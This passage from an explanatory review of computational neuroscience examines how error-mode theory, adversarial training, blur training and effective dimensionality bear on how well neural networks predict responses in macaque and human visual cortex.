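| 0.135, 0.068, 0.068, 0.068 (first population) | 0.338 | 0.179 | 3.57 |
| 0.019, 0.203, 0.203, 0.203 (second population) | 0.627 | 0.351 | 3.18 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
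| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The second population has a larger error than the first because its radius is nearly twice as large, while its dimension is slightly smaller. The two invented sets have the same error, but in one the regression makes some error on every pattern, while in the other it makes a large error on one pattern and none on the rest. The radius and dimension distinguish these two cases, which a single error score cannot do.

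A small radius doesn't by itself mean a model is good, because a given total error has a small radius whenever many eigenvectors share it. The radius and dimension also depend on the number of images, so they should be compared only within one image set. An error of 0.4 shared equally among the 135 textures has a radius of 0.034, while the same error shared among the 3,200 object images has a radius of 0.007. The radius and dimension also don't identify the eigenvectors responsible, since the error modes (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.4) have the same values for both.

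Error mode i measures the error that arises because the neural responses contain pattern i, wherever in the prediction that error appears. The error that lies along eigenvector i is a different quantity, which the formulas of Simon and colleagues give as (1 − L_i)² W_i + L_i² E_g / p. For the second population in the example, the dog-or-car pattern causes an error of only 0.019, because the neurons' responses barely contain it. But an error of 0.162 lies along it, because the regression wrongly fits responses to other patterns as differences between dogs and cars. Both ways of dividing the error add up to 0.627, but the second spreads it almost evenly, with a dimension of 4.00 instead of 3.18. D_em therefore measures how many patterns in the neural responses are hard to predict from the network, not how many kinds of mistake the predictions contain.

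Across the networks that Canatar and colleagues tested, stages with similar prediction errors varied in radius and dimension. They varied less than the researchers had expected, who could not say whether the networks' design or a mathematical constraint was the cause.

### Separating the eigenvalues from the eigenvectors

E_g depends on the eigenvalues only through E_i and on the eigenvectors only through the alignment coefficients W_i, so a researcher can calculate the error of a hypothetical network that has the eigenvalues of one real network and the alignment coefficients of another. If this error is close to that of the network that supplied the alignment coefficients, the eigenvectors explain the difference in error between the two real networks, and if it is close to that of the network that supplied the eigenvalues, the eigenvalues explain it.

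Canatar and colleagues first used this method to compare the first and last stages of each network. For V1, eigenvalues from the early stage gave a lower error whichever stage the alignment coefficients came from, so the advantage of early stages came mainly from the spectrum. For IT, alignment coefficients from the late stage gave a lower error, mainly by reducing the radius.

Compared with randomly initialised networks, trained networks had a smaller radius and a larger dimension in V2, V4 and IT. The smaller radius outweighed the larger dimension, so the error fell. In ResNet50's predictions of IT, the improvement came from the alignment coefficients. The random network had a much steeper spectrum, but giving it the trained network's eigenvalues hardly changed the error. By the same method, the lower V1 error of robust networks is due mainly to their alignment.

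The pairing is a calculation that matches the i-th eigenvalue of one network with the i-th alignment coefficient of the other, and a real network with that combination may not exist. This is a reasonable way to find which factor matters more, but it doesn't show how to build a network with the better score.

Elmoznino and Bonner had proposed that networks with higher effective dimensionality predict the visual cortex better. Effective dimensionality depends only on the eigenvalues, so the theory gives no reason to expect a consistent relationship. Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four areas when they used all of a stage's activations. They found a fairly strong one in IT when they averaged each channel over all positions in the image, which is close to what Elmoznino and Bonner had done.

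### How well the theory matches real regressions

To test the formula, Canatar and colleagues ran the regressions and compared the measured errors with the calculated ones. They used 516 stages from 32 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and networks with recurrent connections modelled on the brain. For each stage and brain area, they trained the regression on a random 60% of the images and averaged the error over five such samples.

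| Area | Images | Training images | Agreement between theory and regression (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 135 textures | 81 | 0.9 |
| V2 | 135 textures | 81 | 0.9 |
| V4 | 3,200 objects | 1,920 | 0.97 |
| IT | 3,200 objects | 1,920 | 0.97 |

The theoretical predictions match the regression results closely enough to justify using the formula to explain differences between networks. The match is looser for V1 and V2, and V1 is the only one of the four areas where Canatar and colleagues found a clear advantage for robust networks. If two stages differ in V1 by less than the typical gap between theory and regression, the difference could be an artefact of the approximation.

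Despite this agreement, the formula can't forecast how well a network will predict new neurons, because calculating W_i requires the neurons' responses to every image, including the held-out ones. Simon and colleagues call this kind of formula an "omniscient" estimator because it uses information that a real regression lacks. It is meant to explain an error that researchers could measure directly.

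Agreement also worsened as Canatar and colleagues moved more images into the training set. They attribute this to the finite number of images. The theory needs the eigenvalues a network would have over unlimited images, and a finite sample tends to underestimate the smallest ones. These matter most when the training set is large, because by then the regression has learned the strong patterns.

### Small image sets, one penalty and noisy neurons

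The 135 textures are a narrow basis for conclusions about V1 and V2. For V1, Canatar and colleagues repeated the comparison of trained and random networks on a second data set of 1,250 natural images and saw the same overall trends. For V2, V4 and IT, they had one data set each. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors both change with the images, so a network's error modes on textures may not resemble those on photographs.

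The regressions also used the same nearly zero ridge penalty for every network and neuron, on the grounds that κ already acts as a penalty. This seems to have worked for the full activations, but for the averaged activations it gave unusually high errors in several cases, so Canatar and colleagues chose the best penalty for each stage instead. In a simple model with equal eigenvalues, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the best penalty equals the variance of the noise in the responses. A near-zero penalty is therefore a poor choice for noisy neurons, and a different one could change which network predicts them best.

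The most serious omission in the version of the theory for neurons is the noise term, which the original theory includes. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR10 with noisy labels, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the error could rise to a peak as they added training images and then fall again, because the regression was fitting the noise.

In practice, noise in the recordings enters the alignment coefficients. Noise that varies independently from image to image adds equally, on average, to the squared response along every eigenvector, including the weak ones that the regression can hardly learn. This increases E_g and usually the dimension, but neither increase reflects a fault in the network. If noise makes up 30% of the total squared response and 40% of the images are held out, it contributes at least about 0.12 to E_g for every network. The noise is the same for two networks compared on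 the same recordings, so their ranking may not change, but the absolute values of E_g, R_em and D_em for V1 and IT partly reflect how noisy each recording was.

The number of recorded neurons matters less for the theory of error modes than for CKA, which underestimates similarity when a recording covers few neurons. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) traced that bias to the way eigenvectors calculated from a small sample of neurons mix together the eigenvectors of the whole population. They propose a correction for CKA and canonical correlation analysis, a related measure. The theory of error modes avoids this mixing because it takes its eigenvectors from the network, where researchers can record every unit. A small sample of neurons still makes the alignment coefficients less certain, since they describe only the neurons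 near the electrodes.

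## How does adversarial training change the error modes of ResNet50?

Adversarial training makes the early stages of ResNet50 better at predicting V1. In V2, V4 and IT, it barely changes the prediction error but concentrates it in fewer error modes. Canatar and colleagues found this by comparing a standard ResNet50 with one trained adversarially with an l2 perturbation limit of 3, at sixteen model stages for each visual area. They used the same images, training split and ridge penalty for both networks.

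### Results in each area

| Area | Model stages | Prediction error (E_g), robust compared with standard | Radius (R_em) | Dimension (D_em) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Early | Lower | Lower | Little changed |
| V1 | Late | No difference | Higher | Lower |
| V2, V4 and IT | All | Little difference | Higher | Lower |

For the late V1 stages, Canatar and colleagues describe only the error and the dimension, but these imply a higher radius because the error is the radius times the square root of the dimension. If the dimension falls by a fifth and the error stays the same, the radius must rise by about 12%.

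Canatar and colleagues conclude that the improvement in the early V1 stages was shared fairly equally across the error modes. If every mode shrinks by the same fraction, the radius shrinks by that fraction too and the dimension stays the same. However, an unchanged dimension doesn't prove that the modes shrank equally. Suppose a standard network has error modes of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give a dimension of 3. Halving them all keeps the dimension at 3, but so does changing them to 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which cuts the first to a sixth of its size and increases the second by half.

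In V2, V4 and IT, the robust network's error has a higher radius and lower dimension than the standard network's, which means that more of it is concentrated in a small number of modes. Standard training has the opposite effect on a network with random weights, lowering the radius and raising the dimension in all three areas. The robust network is still a much better model than a random one, because its total error is close to the standard network's.

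### How the error can stay the same but become more concentrated

An error mode is the product of two factors: the share of the neural response along an eigenvector and the proportion of that share that the regression fails to learn. Increasing the second factor alone raises the total error. Because the shares add up to 1, increasing the first raises the total only if the added share comes from patterns that the regression learns better. The calculation below applies the formulas from the previous section to two invented networks. Both receive the four images of dogs and cars indoors and outdoors, with two training images and no ridge penalty, and dog versus car is the strongest pattern in both.

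| | Invented standard network | Invented robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Share of the neural response along each eigenvector | 60%, then 13.3% for each of the other three | 68%, then 10.7% for each of the other three |
| Error modes | 0.116, 0.090, 0.090, 0.090 | 0.193, 0.064, 0.064, 0.064 |
| E_g | 0.386 | 0.385 |
| R_em | 0.194 | 0.222 |
| D_em | 3.95 | 3.00 |

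The two networks have almost the same error, but half of the robust network's error comes from a single mode. This dog-or-car mode is larger partly because more of the neurons' response follows that pattern, which is better alignment. The pattern's eigenvalue is also smaller, so the regression learns less of it from the same two images. A lower error mode dimension can therefore come from better alignment, a less helpful spectrum or both, so it doesn't show that a network is a worse model of the brain.

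### Swapping eigenvalues and alignment coefficients

Canatar and colleagues separated these two causes for V1 by applying the swap from the previous section to the standard and robust ResNet50. At each stage, they calculated the V1 error for all four ways of pairing either network's eigenvalues with either network's alignment coefficients.

At all stages, the robust network's alignment coefficients gave a lower error than the standard network's. In the first eight stages, they lowered the error by reducing the radius, and the choice of eigenvalues made almost no difference. In the last eight stages, the choice of eigenvalues also affected the error.

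The direction of the late effect follows from combining two results. Robust alignment alone lowers the error in the late stages, yet the real robust network has no lower error there than the real standard one. The robust eigenvalues must therefore raise the error enough to cancel the gain. The invented networks show the same pattern when their eigenvalues and alignment coefficients are swapped:

| | Standard alignment | Robust alignment |
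|---|---|---|
| Standard eigenvalues | 0.386 | 0.348 |
| Robust eigenvalues | 0.411 | 0.385 |

The best combination is the standard eigenvalues with the robust alignment, which neither real network has. Comparing the real networks' total errors would not show that adversarial training had changed anything useful. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic, so they are not evidence that robust networks have flatter spectra on textures.

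The V2 results also support the importance of alignment. The V1 and V2 recordings use the same 135 textures, so a given stage of ResNet50 has the same activations, eigenvalues and eigenvectors for both areas. The proportion of each pattern that the regression fails to learn is also the same, because it depends only on the eigenvalues and the number of training images. When the robust network predicts V1 better but V2 no better, the difference must therefore come from the neurons' responses and how they line up with the network's eigenvectors. A change that made the activations easier to regress on in general would have lowered the error in both areas. Noisier recordings in V2 could hide a small improvement there, though.

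Canatar and colleagues did not identify which features of the textures produce the better alignment with V1. Fine detail is a plausible candidate. If some of the standard network's strong patterns come from fine stripes that few V1 neurons prefer, weakening the response to those stripes would leave strong patterns that V1 neurons follow more closely. Canatar and colleagues ran the robust swap only for V1, so it is unknown whether eigenvalues or alignment cause the concentration of error in V2, V4 and IT.

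### Networks trained with l2 and l-infinity limits

In their supplement, Canatar and colleagues repeated the comparison for a ResNet50 trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They found its error mode geometry very similar to that of the l2 network in all four areas, and took this as a sign that adversarial training has a consistent effect.

The two networks agree even though their limits allow quite different perturbations. If the concentration of error depended on which perturbations a network had learned to resist, we would expect them to differ. Both kinds of training penalise reliance on features that small changes can reverse, which may cause the concentration.

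The two comparisons are not independent, however, because both robust networks come from MadryLab, have the same architecture and are compared with the same standard network. Anything unusual about that standard network would appear in both comparisons as a difference between robust and standard training. For the l-infinity network, the supplement compares only error modes and does not repeat the swap, so there is no direct evidence that that network's V1 advantage also comes from alignment.

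### The standard network's training recipe

The standard network is probably unusual, because it seems to use the newer of PyTorch's two sets of ResNet50 weights. Its accuracy of 80.63% is far closer to that set's 80.858% than to the older set's 76.13%. Canatar and colleagues also report 81.71% for ResNet101 and 82.25% for ResNet152, close to the 81.886% and 82.284% that PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) gives for the newer recipe. The newer weights are what a programmer gets by requesting the default weights, according to PyTorch's documentation page for *resnet50*.

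The small shortfalls also fit this explanation. In Canatar and colleagues' test, the three robust networks scored between 1.2 and 1.7 points below MadryLab's own figures, so the test seems to have been slightly harder than usual. It would be odd for the same test to raise the score of the older standard weights by 4.5 points.

The newer recipe, which PyTorch published two years after MadryLab released its robust networks, differs from the older one in many ways:

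- It trains for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 90.
- It trains on image crops 176 pixels wide instead of 224, though it tests at 224.
- It blends pairs of training images (mixup), or pastes a patch of one into another (CutMix), and mixes their labels to match.
- It distorts images at random, erases random rectangles from some of them, and slightly softens every label so that the network does not become overconfident.
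- It uses a running average of the weights instead of their final values.

Some of these changes could plausibly affect error modes. Training on smaller crops changes the scale of the edges and stripes in a network's input, and V1 neurons are selective for scale. Longer training makes neural collapse more likely, which would mostly affect the late stages.

The change from an older training recipe to PyTorch's newer one probably doesn't explain the robust networks' error modes. Canatar and colleagues compared the standard ResNet50 with ResNet50 networks trained by SimCLR, MoCo and Barlow Twins, which learn without labels by matching altered copies of the same image. These networks' accuracies ranged from 65.71% to 74.15%, and their training differed from PyTorch's newer recipe at least as much as an ordinary older recipe does, but their error mode geometry showed no clear differences. This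 judgement is based on looking at plots, though, so a small V1 effect could escape notice.

Existing networks allow a cleaner comparison, because Salman and colleagues trained ResNet50 with one recipe at several l2 limits, including zero. If the error mode dimension in IT fell steadily as the limit rose from 0 to 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, the recipe could not be the cause. The same networks would also show whether mild adversarial training, which lowers accuracy by only a few points, already changes the geometry.

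### How far the results generalise

All the robust networks in the comparison are ResNet50s, with one checkpoint for each type of training. The sixteen stages are not independent tests, because each stage computes its activations from those before it, and a quirk of one training run can carry through the whole network. PyTorch's guide recommends three to five runs to test a change in recipe, because random starting weights and other chance factors make results vary, so a single run can't establish the effect. The same caution applies to error modes, since there is no estimate of how much R_em and D_em would differ between two ResNet50s trained identically from different random weights.

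V1 and V2 were tested on the same textures, and V4 and IT on the same images of objects, so the four brain areas also provide fewer than four independent tests. Canatar and colleagues did not run the robust comparison on their second V1 data set, which consists of natural images. That would be a valuable check, because the eigenvalues of a robust ResNet50 behave very differently on textures and on photographs.

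No one seems to have replicated the comparison of robust and standard error modes since 2023, although researchers have reused the measures. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression* (2024) applies R_em and D_em to a form of regression that ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. The error mode dimension fell from layer to layer in networks with random weights, but in trained networks it stayed about the same except for a peak in the last layer. So the measures can also distinguish trained networks from random ones in regression, but this work doesn't involve adversarial training.

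Later work on human brains supports the broader point that networks with similar accuracy can predict different things. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times. For each visual area from V1 to V4, the study identified the activity patterns that recurred reliably across a person's viewings, then measured how well a network's predictions recovered each pattern. In some cases, a trained network and a random network of the same architecture had similar accuracy but recovered different patterns. The study tested ResNet50 but no robust networks.

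Each error mode corresponds to one of the network's own eigenvectors, so the fifth mode of the robust network and the fifth mode of the standard one are different patterns across the images. Comparing the two networks' modes therefore shows how concentrated each network's error is, but not whether both fail to predict the same aspects of the neurons' responses. Nakamura and colleagues' method would help show this, because it uses patterns defined by the brain, which are the same for every network. For reference, they also measured how well one person's brain predicts another's. On average, other people's brains recovered 96% of the most reliable pattern and 87% of the ten most reliable ones, weighted by reliability.

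### The dispute over effective dimensionality

According to the swap experiment, robust networks predict V1 better because of their eigenvectors. Competing research puts more weight on eigenvalues. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024), networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted the visual cortex better, especially IT. Adversarial training makes ResNet50's spectrum steeper on photographs, which usually lowers effective dimensionality, so from this result we would expect robust networks to predict IT worse. But Canatar and colleagues found that adversarial training left IT error almost unchanged.

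Elmoznino and Bonner reason that a network with many strong dimensions is more likely to include the ones a brain area uses. Suppose photographs vary along 100 dimensions and a brain area represents 10 of them. A network that represents 20 dimensions chosen at random will include 2 of the 10 on average, while one that represents 60 will include 6. A network with only 10 dimensions could include all of them, but only if training led it to those 10. Whether the number of dimensions or their alignment with the brain area matters more depends on which varies more among real networks.

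Elmoznino and Bonner studied 568 layers, mostly from ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks, some with random weights and others trained on various tasks and images. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and used the layer to predict responses to 3,200 images at 168 sites in IT. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. The relationship held among networks compared at the same layer, so depth doesn't explain it, and also within untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately. It was weaker in most other areas and absent in monkey V1. They suggest that the textures used to test V1 are too simple to need a rich representation, or that most networks learn the edge detectors needed to predict V1.

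Canatar and colleagues measured effective dimensionality on the images from each neural experiment. They found a fairly strong relationship in IT only after averaging each channel over all positions in the image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done before measuring dimensionality. Canatar and colleagues object that this averaging discards variation that matters for prediction.

Elmoznino and Bonner argue that averaging measures how many kinds of feature a network represents, without counting the same feature again at each location. They found that the relationship was weaker without averaging. They also warn against comparing effective dimensionality across architectures, because normalisation layers and other design choices can change the spectrum without making the features richer. They gave this as a reason for an earlier null result by Conwell and colleagues. It may also apply to Canatar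 and colleagues, who pooled ResNets with vision transformers and several other designs. But mixing architectures can't fully explain Canatar and colleagues' result, because the same mixture showed the relationship in IT once they averaged over positions.

Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, compared a ResNet50 with brain scans of eight people. They reduced either the number of positions in the network's activations or the number of channels. Reducing positions greatly weakened the match with V1 to V4 but hardly affected the match with higher visual areas, while reducing channels weakened the match with the higher areas. Averaging over positions therefore removes much of what early visual areas share with the network, which helps to explain why averaged dimensionality is linked to prediction in IT but not in V1.

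The importance of high dimensionality also depends on the measure of similarity. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* cut networks to fewer than ten dimensions without much loss, but it measured representational similarity. Shen and colleagues note that such measures give little weight to the many low-variance dimensions. Regression can amplify a low-variance dimension if it helps to predict a neuron, so having many dimensions can help a network under regression but hardly at all under representational similarity.

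Correlations across existing networks can't show whether raising a network's dimensionality would improve its predictions. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) came closer to testing this in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet50 networks with SimCLR on a small part of ImageNet and penalised the gap between a target and the power-law exponent of one late layer's spectrum. Higher exponents lowered the layer's effective dimensionality. They then measured how well the layer predicted IT responses to 3,200 images, and how well the IT neurons predicted the layer's units, which is called reverse predictivity. Muzellec and Kar (2025) proposed this second measure in *Reverse Predictivity* and found that it depends on both feature dimensionality and adversarial robustness.

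With the strongest penalty and the highest exponents, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% of the variance. Kostousov and colleagues describe the accompanying loss in ordinary predictivity as modest, but their other figures imply a larger one. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two predictivities, rose from about 20% to 31%, so ordinary predictivity must have fallen from more than 40% to about 33%.

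A loss of that size, alongside a fall in effective dimensionality, seems to support Elmoznino and Bonner. However, at a given penalty strength, ordinary predictivity changed little as the exponent rose. It depended more on the penalty strength, which suggests that interfering with training did more harm than the lower dimensionality itself. The experiment also tests Canatar and colleagues' version of the claim better than the original, because Kostousov and colleagues kept every position in the layer, and Elmoznino and Bonner expect a weaker relationship in that case.

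## Do robust networks predict primary visual cortex better?

Several teams have found that robust networks predict macaque V1 better than standard networks of the same design. Weak adversarial training produces the full gain, and the resulting networks predict V1 only about as well as a bank of hand-designed filters. Training on blurred photographs also improves the match to V1 but leaves networks easy to fool, so robustness itself may not be the cause.

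### The regression on macaque recordings

Kong and colleagues used recordings that Cadena and colleagues published in 2019. Two macaques saw 1,450 natural scenes and 5,800 synthetic images while a 32-channel probe recorded spikes in V1. Each synthetic image had the same statistics as a natural one in the layers of VGG19, a standard convolutional network. After removing images with too few repeated trials, Kong and colleagues had 6,250 images and 166 neurons. About four in five of the images shown were synthetic, so the test depends more on texture-like images than on photographs.

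The regression had four steps:

1. Crop each image to its central 80 by 80 pixels, shrink it to 40 by 40, and surround it with zeros to fill the network's input. Kong and colleagues assumed that the whole input covers 6.4 degrees of the visual field, so the image covers about 1.1 degrees.
2. Record the activations of one layer and reduce them to 1,000 principal components, calculated beforehand from ImageNet photographs.
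3. Fit partial least squares with 25 components on 75% of the images and predict the responses to the rest. Repeat this for 20 random splits.
4. Correlate the predicted and measured responses of each neuron, correct for noise, and take the median across neurons.

The second step could slightly disadvantage standard networks, because their eigenspectra fall more slowly, leaving more variance beyond the thousandth component.

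In every network, shallow to middle layers predicted V1 best. The robust ResNet50 predicted most of the neurons better than the standard one did, and the robust ResNet18 also predicted V1 better than its standard version (p < 0.01 for both). Kong and colleagues calculated these p-values by resampling the neurons 10,000 times, so the gain would probably hold for other neurons from the same two monkeys. However, the test doesn't account for differences between monkeys or between training runs.

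### Weak training is enough

Kong and colleagues also tested networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with a range of l2 limits on the adversarial perturbations. In both architectures, V1 predictivity rose as the limit increased from zero, then levelled off at 0.5. Training ResNet50 with a limit of 0.5 lowers its accuracy on clean images by less than 3 percentage points, while a limit of 3 lowers it by 13 points without improving V1 predictivity further.

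The plateau explains why the ResNet18 improved even though it was trained on weak perturbations. Its l-infinity limit of 0.5/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 0.76, which is past the point where the curve flattens. The plateau also makes a lucky training run an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because each limit had its own separately trained network.

### How large the gain is

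In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues had already compared robust networks with a model designed for V1, using a different set of recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons and 450 images of textures and noise. They tested three robust ResNet50 networks, one trained with an l2 perturbation limit of 3 and the others with l-infinity limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Each explained more of the variance in V1 responses than any of 27 networks without adversarial training.

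The V1 model is a fixed bank of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width. Dapello and colleagues took the filters' orientations, spatial frequencies, sizes and shapes from published measurements of V1 neurons. Half of the model's units respond to stripes in a particular position, like V1's simple cells, and the other half respond wherever the stripes fall, like its complex cells. The model explained 0.375 of the variance, in the middle of the range for the three robust networks. With the parameters of an earlier Gabor model by Cadena and colleagues, it explained only 0.296.

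Adversarial training on ImageNet brings ResNet50 about as close to V1 as filters whose properties match those measured in V1. Dapello and colleagues did not design their model to compete with models fitted directly to V1 recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how robust networks would do against fitted models.

The best of these models have an explained variance of 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61. If that figure is corrected for noise, as is usual with this method, they still miss more than 60% of the variance a perfect model could explain. Otherwise, some of the missing variance is noise that no model could predict.

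*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports a gain on another architecture, AlexNet, which is an older and shallower convolutional network. The paper tests versions of AlexNet on 103 neurons in V2, including a "V1-like" group for which a baseline V1 model already explains at least 57% of the variance. On this group, an AlexNet adversarially trained with an l2 limit of 3 beat the baseline model, an ordinary AlexNet, and an AlexNet trained to withstand random noise. The only other network to do so was the paper's own, which learned layer by layer without adversarial training.

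This result may help explain why Canatar and colleagues found no clear gain in V2. If adversarial training helps mainly with V2 neurons that behave like V1 neurons, an average over all V2 neurons could hide the improvement.

### The correlation across networks

Kong and colleagues also measured V1 predictivity in the 40 networks whose exponents they had compared. They measured robustness as average accuracy under small attacks with l-infinity, l2 and l1 limits (the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Networks that were more accurate under attack also predicted V1 better, with a correlation of 0.772 (p < 0.001) using partial least squares and 0.696 using ridge regression. Robustness therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation in V1 predictivity between networks with the first method and 48% with the second.

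A correlation like this can arise just because robust networks form one cluster and standard networks another. Dapello and colleagues checked for this in their own set of 30 networks, where the correlation was 0.85. Without the three robust networks it was still 0.73, so the relationship also holds among networks without adversarial training.

The plateau at an l2 limit of 0.5 is consistent with these correlations because the attacks were very small. The l2 attack had a limit of 0.15, which a network trained with a limit of 0.5 should already resist well. Stronger training can then lower accuracy under attack because it lowers accuracy on clean images. When Dapello and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, the correlation with V1 rose to 0.94.

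The relationship is much weaker in a larger and more recent set of networks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 networks, including vision transformers, with Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour. They used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone.

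| l-infinity limit of the attack | Variation in accuracy under attack explained by the average neural score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 0.0008 |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.03 |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.07 |

The smallest limit is the same as in the l-infinity attack of Kong and colleagues, so the strength of the attack can't explain the whole difference. The average neural score mixes V1 with later areas and includes many benchmarks of single properties, such as sharpness of orientation tuning. But V1 didn't stand out among the individual benchmarks either. Accuracy under the largest attack correlated most positively with the benchmark for V2 responses to textures, and accuracy under smaller attacks correlated most positively with V4 and IT benchmarks. The link between robustness and V1 therefore seems to depend on which networks researchers compare.

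These correlations don't show that robustness causes better predictions of V1, because the networks also differ in architecture, size and training, any of which could affect both robustness and the match to V1. Comparing two networks of the same architecture, only one of them adversarially trained, is closer to an experiment. Such comparisons show that adversarial training improves the match, at least in the architectures tested. But adversarial training also changes which features a network uses, and another method that produced the same change might improve the match equally well without making the network robust.

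### Lower spatial frequencies

The leading explanation is that adversarial training moves a network's preferences away from fine stripes, which few V1 neurons prefer. Kong and colleagues used the Gabor patches described earlier to score how closely each network's preferred spatial frequencies matched V1's. Across the 40 networks, this score correlated with V1 predictivity at 0.663.

If the shift in frequency were the whole explanation, robustness would correlate only weakly with V1 predictivity among networks with the same frequency score. A partial correlation tests this by measuring how two quantities are related after removing what each shares with a third. The "held constant" columns below are calculated from the correlations that Kong and colleagues report.

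| Correlation with V1 predictivity | Partial least squares | With the other measure held constant | Ridge regression | With the other measure held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0.772 | 0.65 | 0.696 | 0.53 |
| Spatial-frequency score | 0.663 | 0.46 | 0.565 | 0.23 |

Accuracy under attack remains the better predictor, so the frequency score explains only part of the relationship. Spatial frequency could still play a larger role, because the score counts which stripes each unit prefers but leaves out how strongly the unit responds to them. Even if spatial frequency were the true cause, a measure this crude would leave some of the correlation unexplained.

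### Blur and noise

Blurring an image removes its fine detail, so training on blurred images should also move a network towards lower frequencies. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained three versions of each of eight convolutional architectures, including ResNet18 and ResNet50. One version was trained only on clear images. The weak-blur version was trained on mostly clear images and some blurred ones. The strong-blur version was trained on images blurred by 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels (the standard deviation of the blur) in equal proportions.

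Networks trained with strong blur preferred the lowest spatial frequencies, while standard networks preferred the highest. Strong blur improved predictions of V1 neurons on Brain-Score's recordings (p = 0.005). Both strong and weak blur improved predictions on another set of macaque recordings with thousands of natural and synthetic images, apparently the one Kong and colleagues used (p = 0.003 and p = 0.002). The monkeys had seen only clear images, so blur training did not help merely by preparing the networks for blurred ones.

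Blur training made the networks only slightly harder to fool. Under an attack with an l2 limit of 1, average accuracy was 4.5% for standard networks, 7.1% for weak blur and 12.0% for strong blur. Weak blur improved the match to V1 with almost no gain in robustness, which is the best evidence that a network doesn't need to be robust to match V1 better. However, Jang and Tong did not compare blur training with adversarial training, so the two may improve the match by different amounts or through different changes.

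Blur training did not improve three vision transformers' predictions of single neurons in monkeys. Jang and Tong also trained one AlexNet on images that were blurred progressively towards the edges, like peripheral vision. This network seemed to predict macaque V2, V4 and IT somewhat better, but they report no such improvement for V1.

*Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports that networks predict V1 better after adversarial training, and also after training to classify images with random noise added, as is done for a defence called random smoothing. In photographs, fine detail usually has much less contrast than coarse patterns, so the same amount of noise obscures fine detail first. Blur, random noise and adversarial perturbations could therefore all make a network rely less on fine detail.

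The type of noise seems to matter. An AlexNet trained against random noise predicted V1-like neurons in V2 less well than one trained against adversarial perturbations. The random noise came from a distribution chosen to be damaging, unlike the simple noise used for random smoothing.

Straightening is another possible explanation. If each frame of a film is treated as a list of pixel values, the frames trace a winding path, and V1's responses to them trace a straighter one. Robust networks also straighten these paths, even though they learn only from still images. *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* reports that networks with straighter paths predicted V1 better. Like the correlation with robustness, this correlation could be a side effect of some other change.

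### Human V1

Jang and Tong found a similar benefit of blur training in brain scans of ten people who viewed images of objects. The images were clear, blurred by low-pass filtering, or high-pass filtered to leave only edges and fine detail. For each network and each visual area, they measured which images evoked similar responses, then compared the networks with the visual areas. Blur-trained networks matched V1 better than standard ones, and training with strong blur helped more than training with weak blur.

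Results with high-pass filtered images, which keep only fine detail, may explain this. Early visual areas responded similarly to different objects in these images, whereas standard networks still told them apart easily. Blur-trained networks confused the objects more, as the human visual cortex did.

Among the neural benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues tested, scores on those based on human brain scans, including one for V1, typically had the most negative correlations with accuracy under adversarial attack. These benchmarks compare similarities between images, whereas the macaque V1 benchmark uses regression, so the difference in results may reflect the method as well as the species.

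### Which changes matter

Better-aligned eigenvectors and lower spatial frequencies are compatible explanations, because responding less to fine stripes could produce the better alignment that Canatar and colleagues found in their swap experiment.

Part of the robust networks' advantage could also come from an assumed input width that suits them. Kong and colleagues set the width to 6.4 degrees of visual angle for every network, and Dapello and colleagues set it to 8. A standard network that prefers stripes too fine for V1 might match V1 better if the images were shrunk further, because the stripes that V1 neurons prefer would then be finer in the network's input.

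The following tests could separate the explanations.

| Test | Result that would favour lower frequencies or smoothing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show V1 images to each network at several sizes and keep the best | The standard network catches up with the robust one | None in these comparisons, which used one size for all networks |
| Blur the input to a standard network without retraining it | V1 predictivity rises to the robust network's level | None in these comparisons |
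| Train the same architecture with blur, with random noise and adversarially, then compare networks with matched frequency preferences | The V1 gains are equal | Partial: Jang and Tong tested blur without adversarial training |
| Repeat the eigenvector swap after removing fine detail from the images | The robust network's advantage in alignment disappears | None: Canatar and colleagues used unfiltered textures |

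Kong and colleagues suggest that V1 may prefer coarser stripes because this protects vision from tiny disturbances in the image. They also note that infants see poorly at first, so their cortex receives blurred images. Jang and Tong consider blur a more natural influence than adversarial noise, because people constantly see blurred images, in peripheral vision and whenever their eyes have not yet focused. Experiments show that training with either blur or adversarial noise can make a network more like V1, but they don't show which pressure shaped V1 itself.

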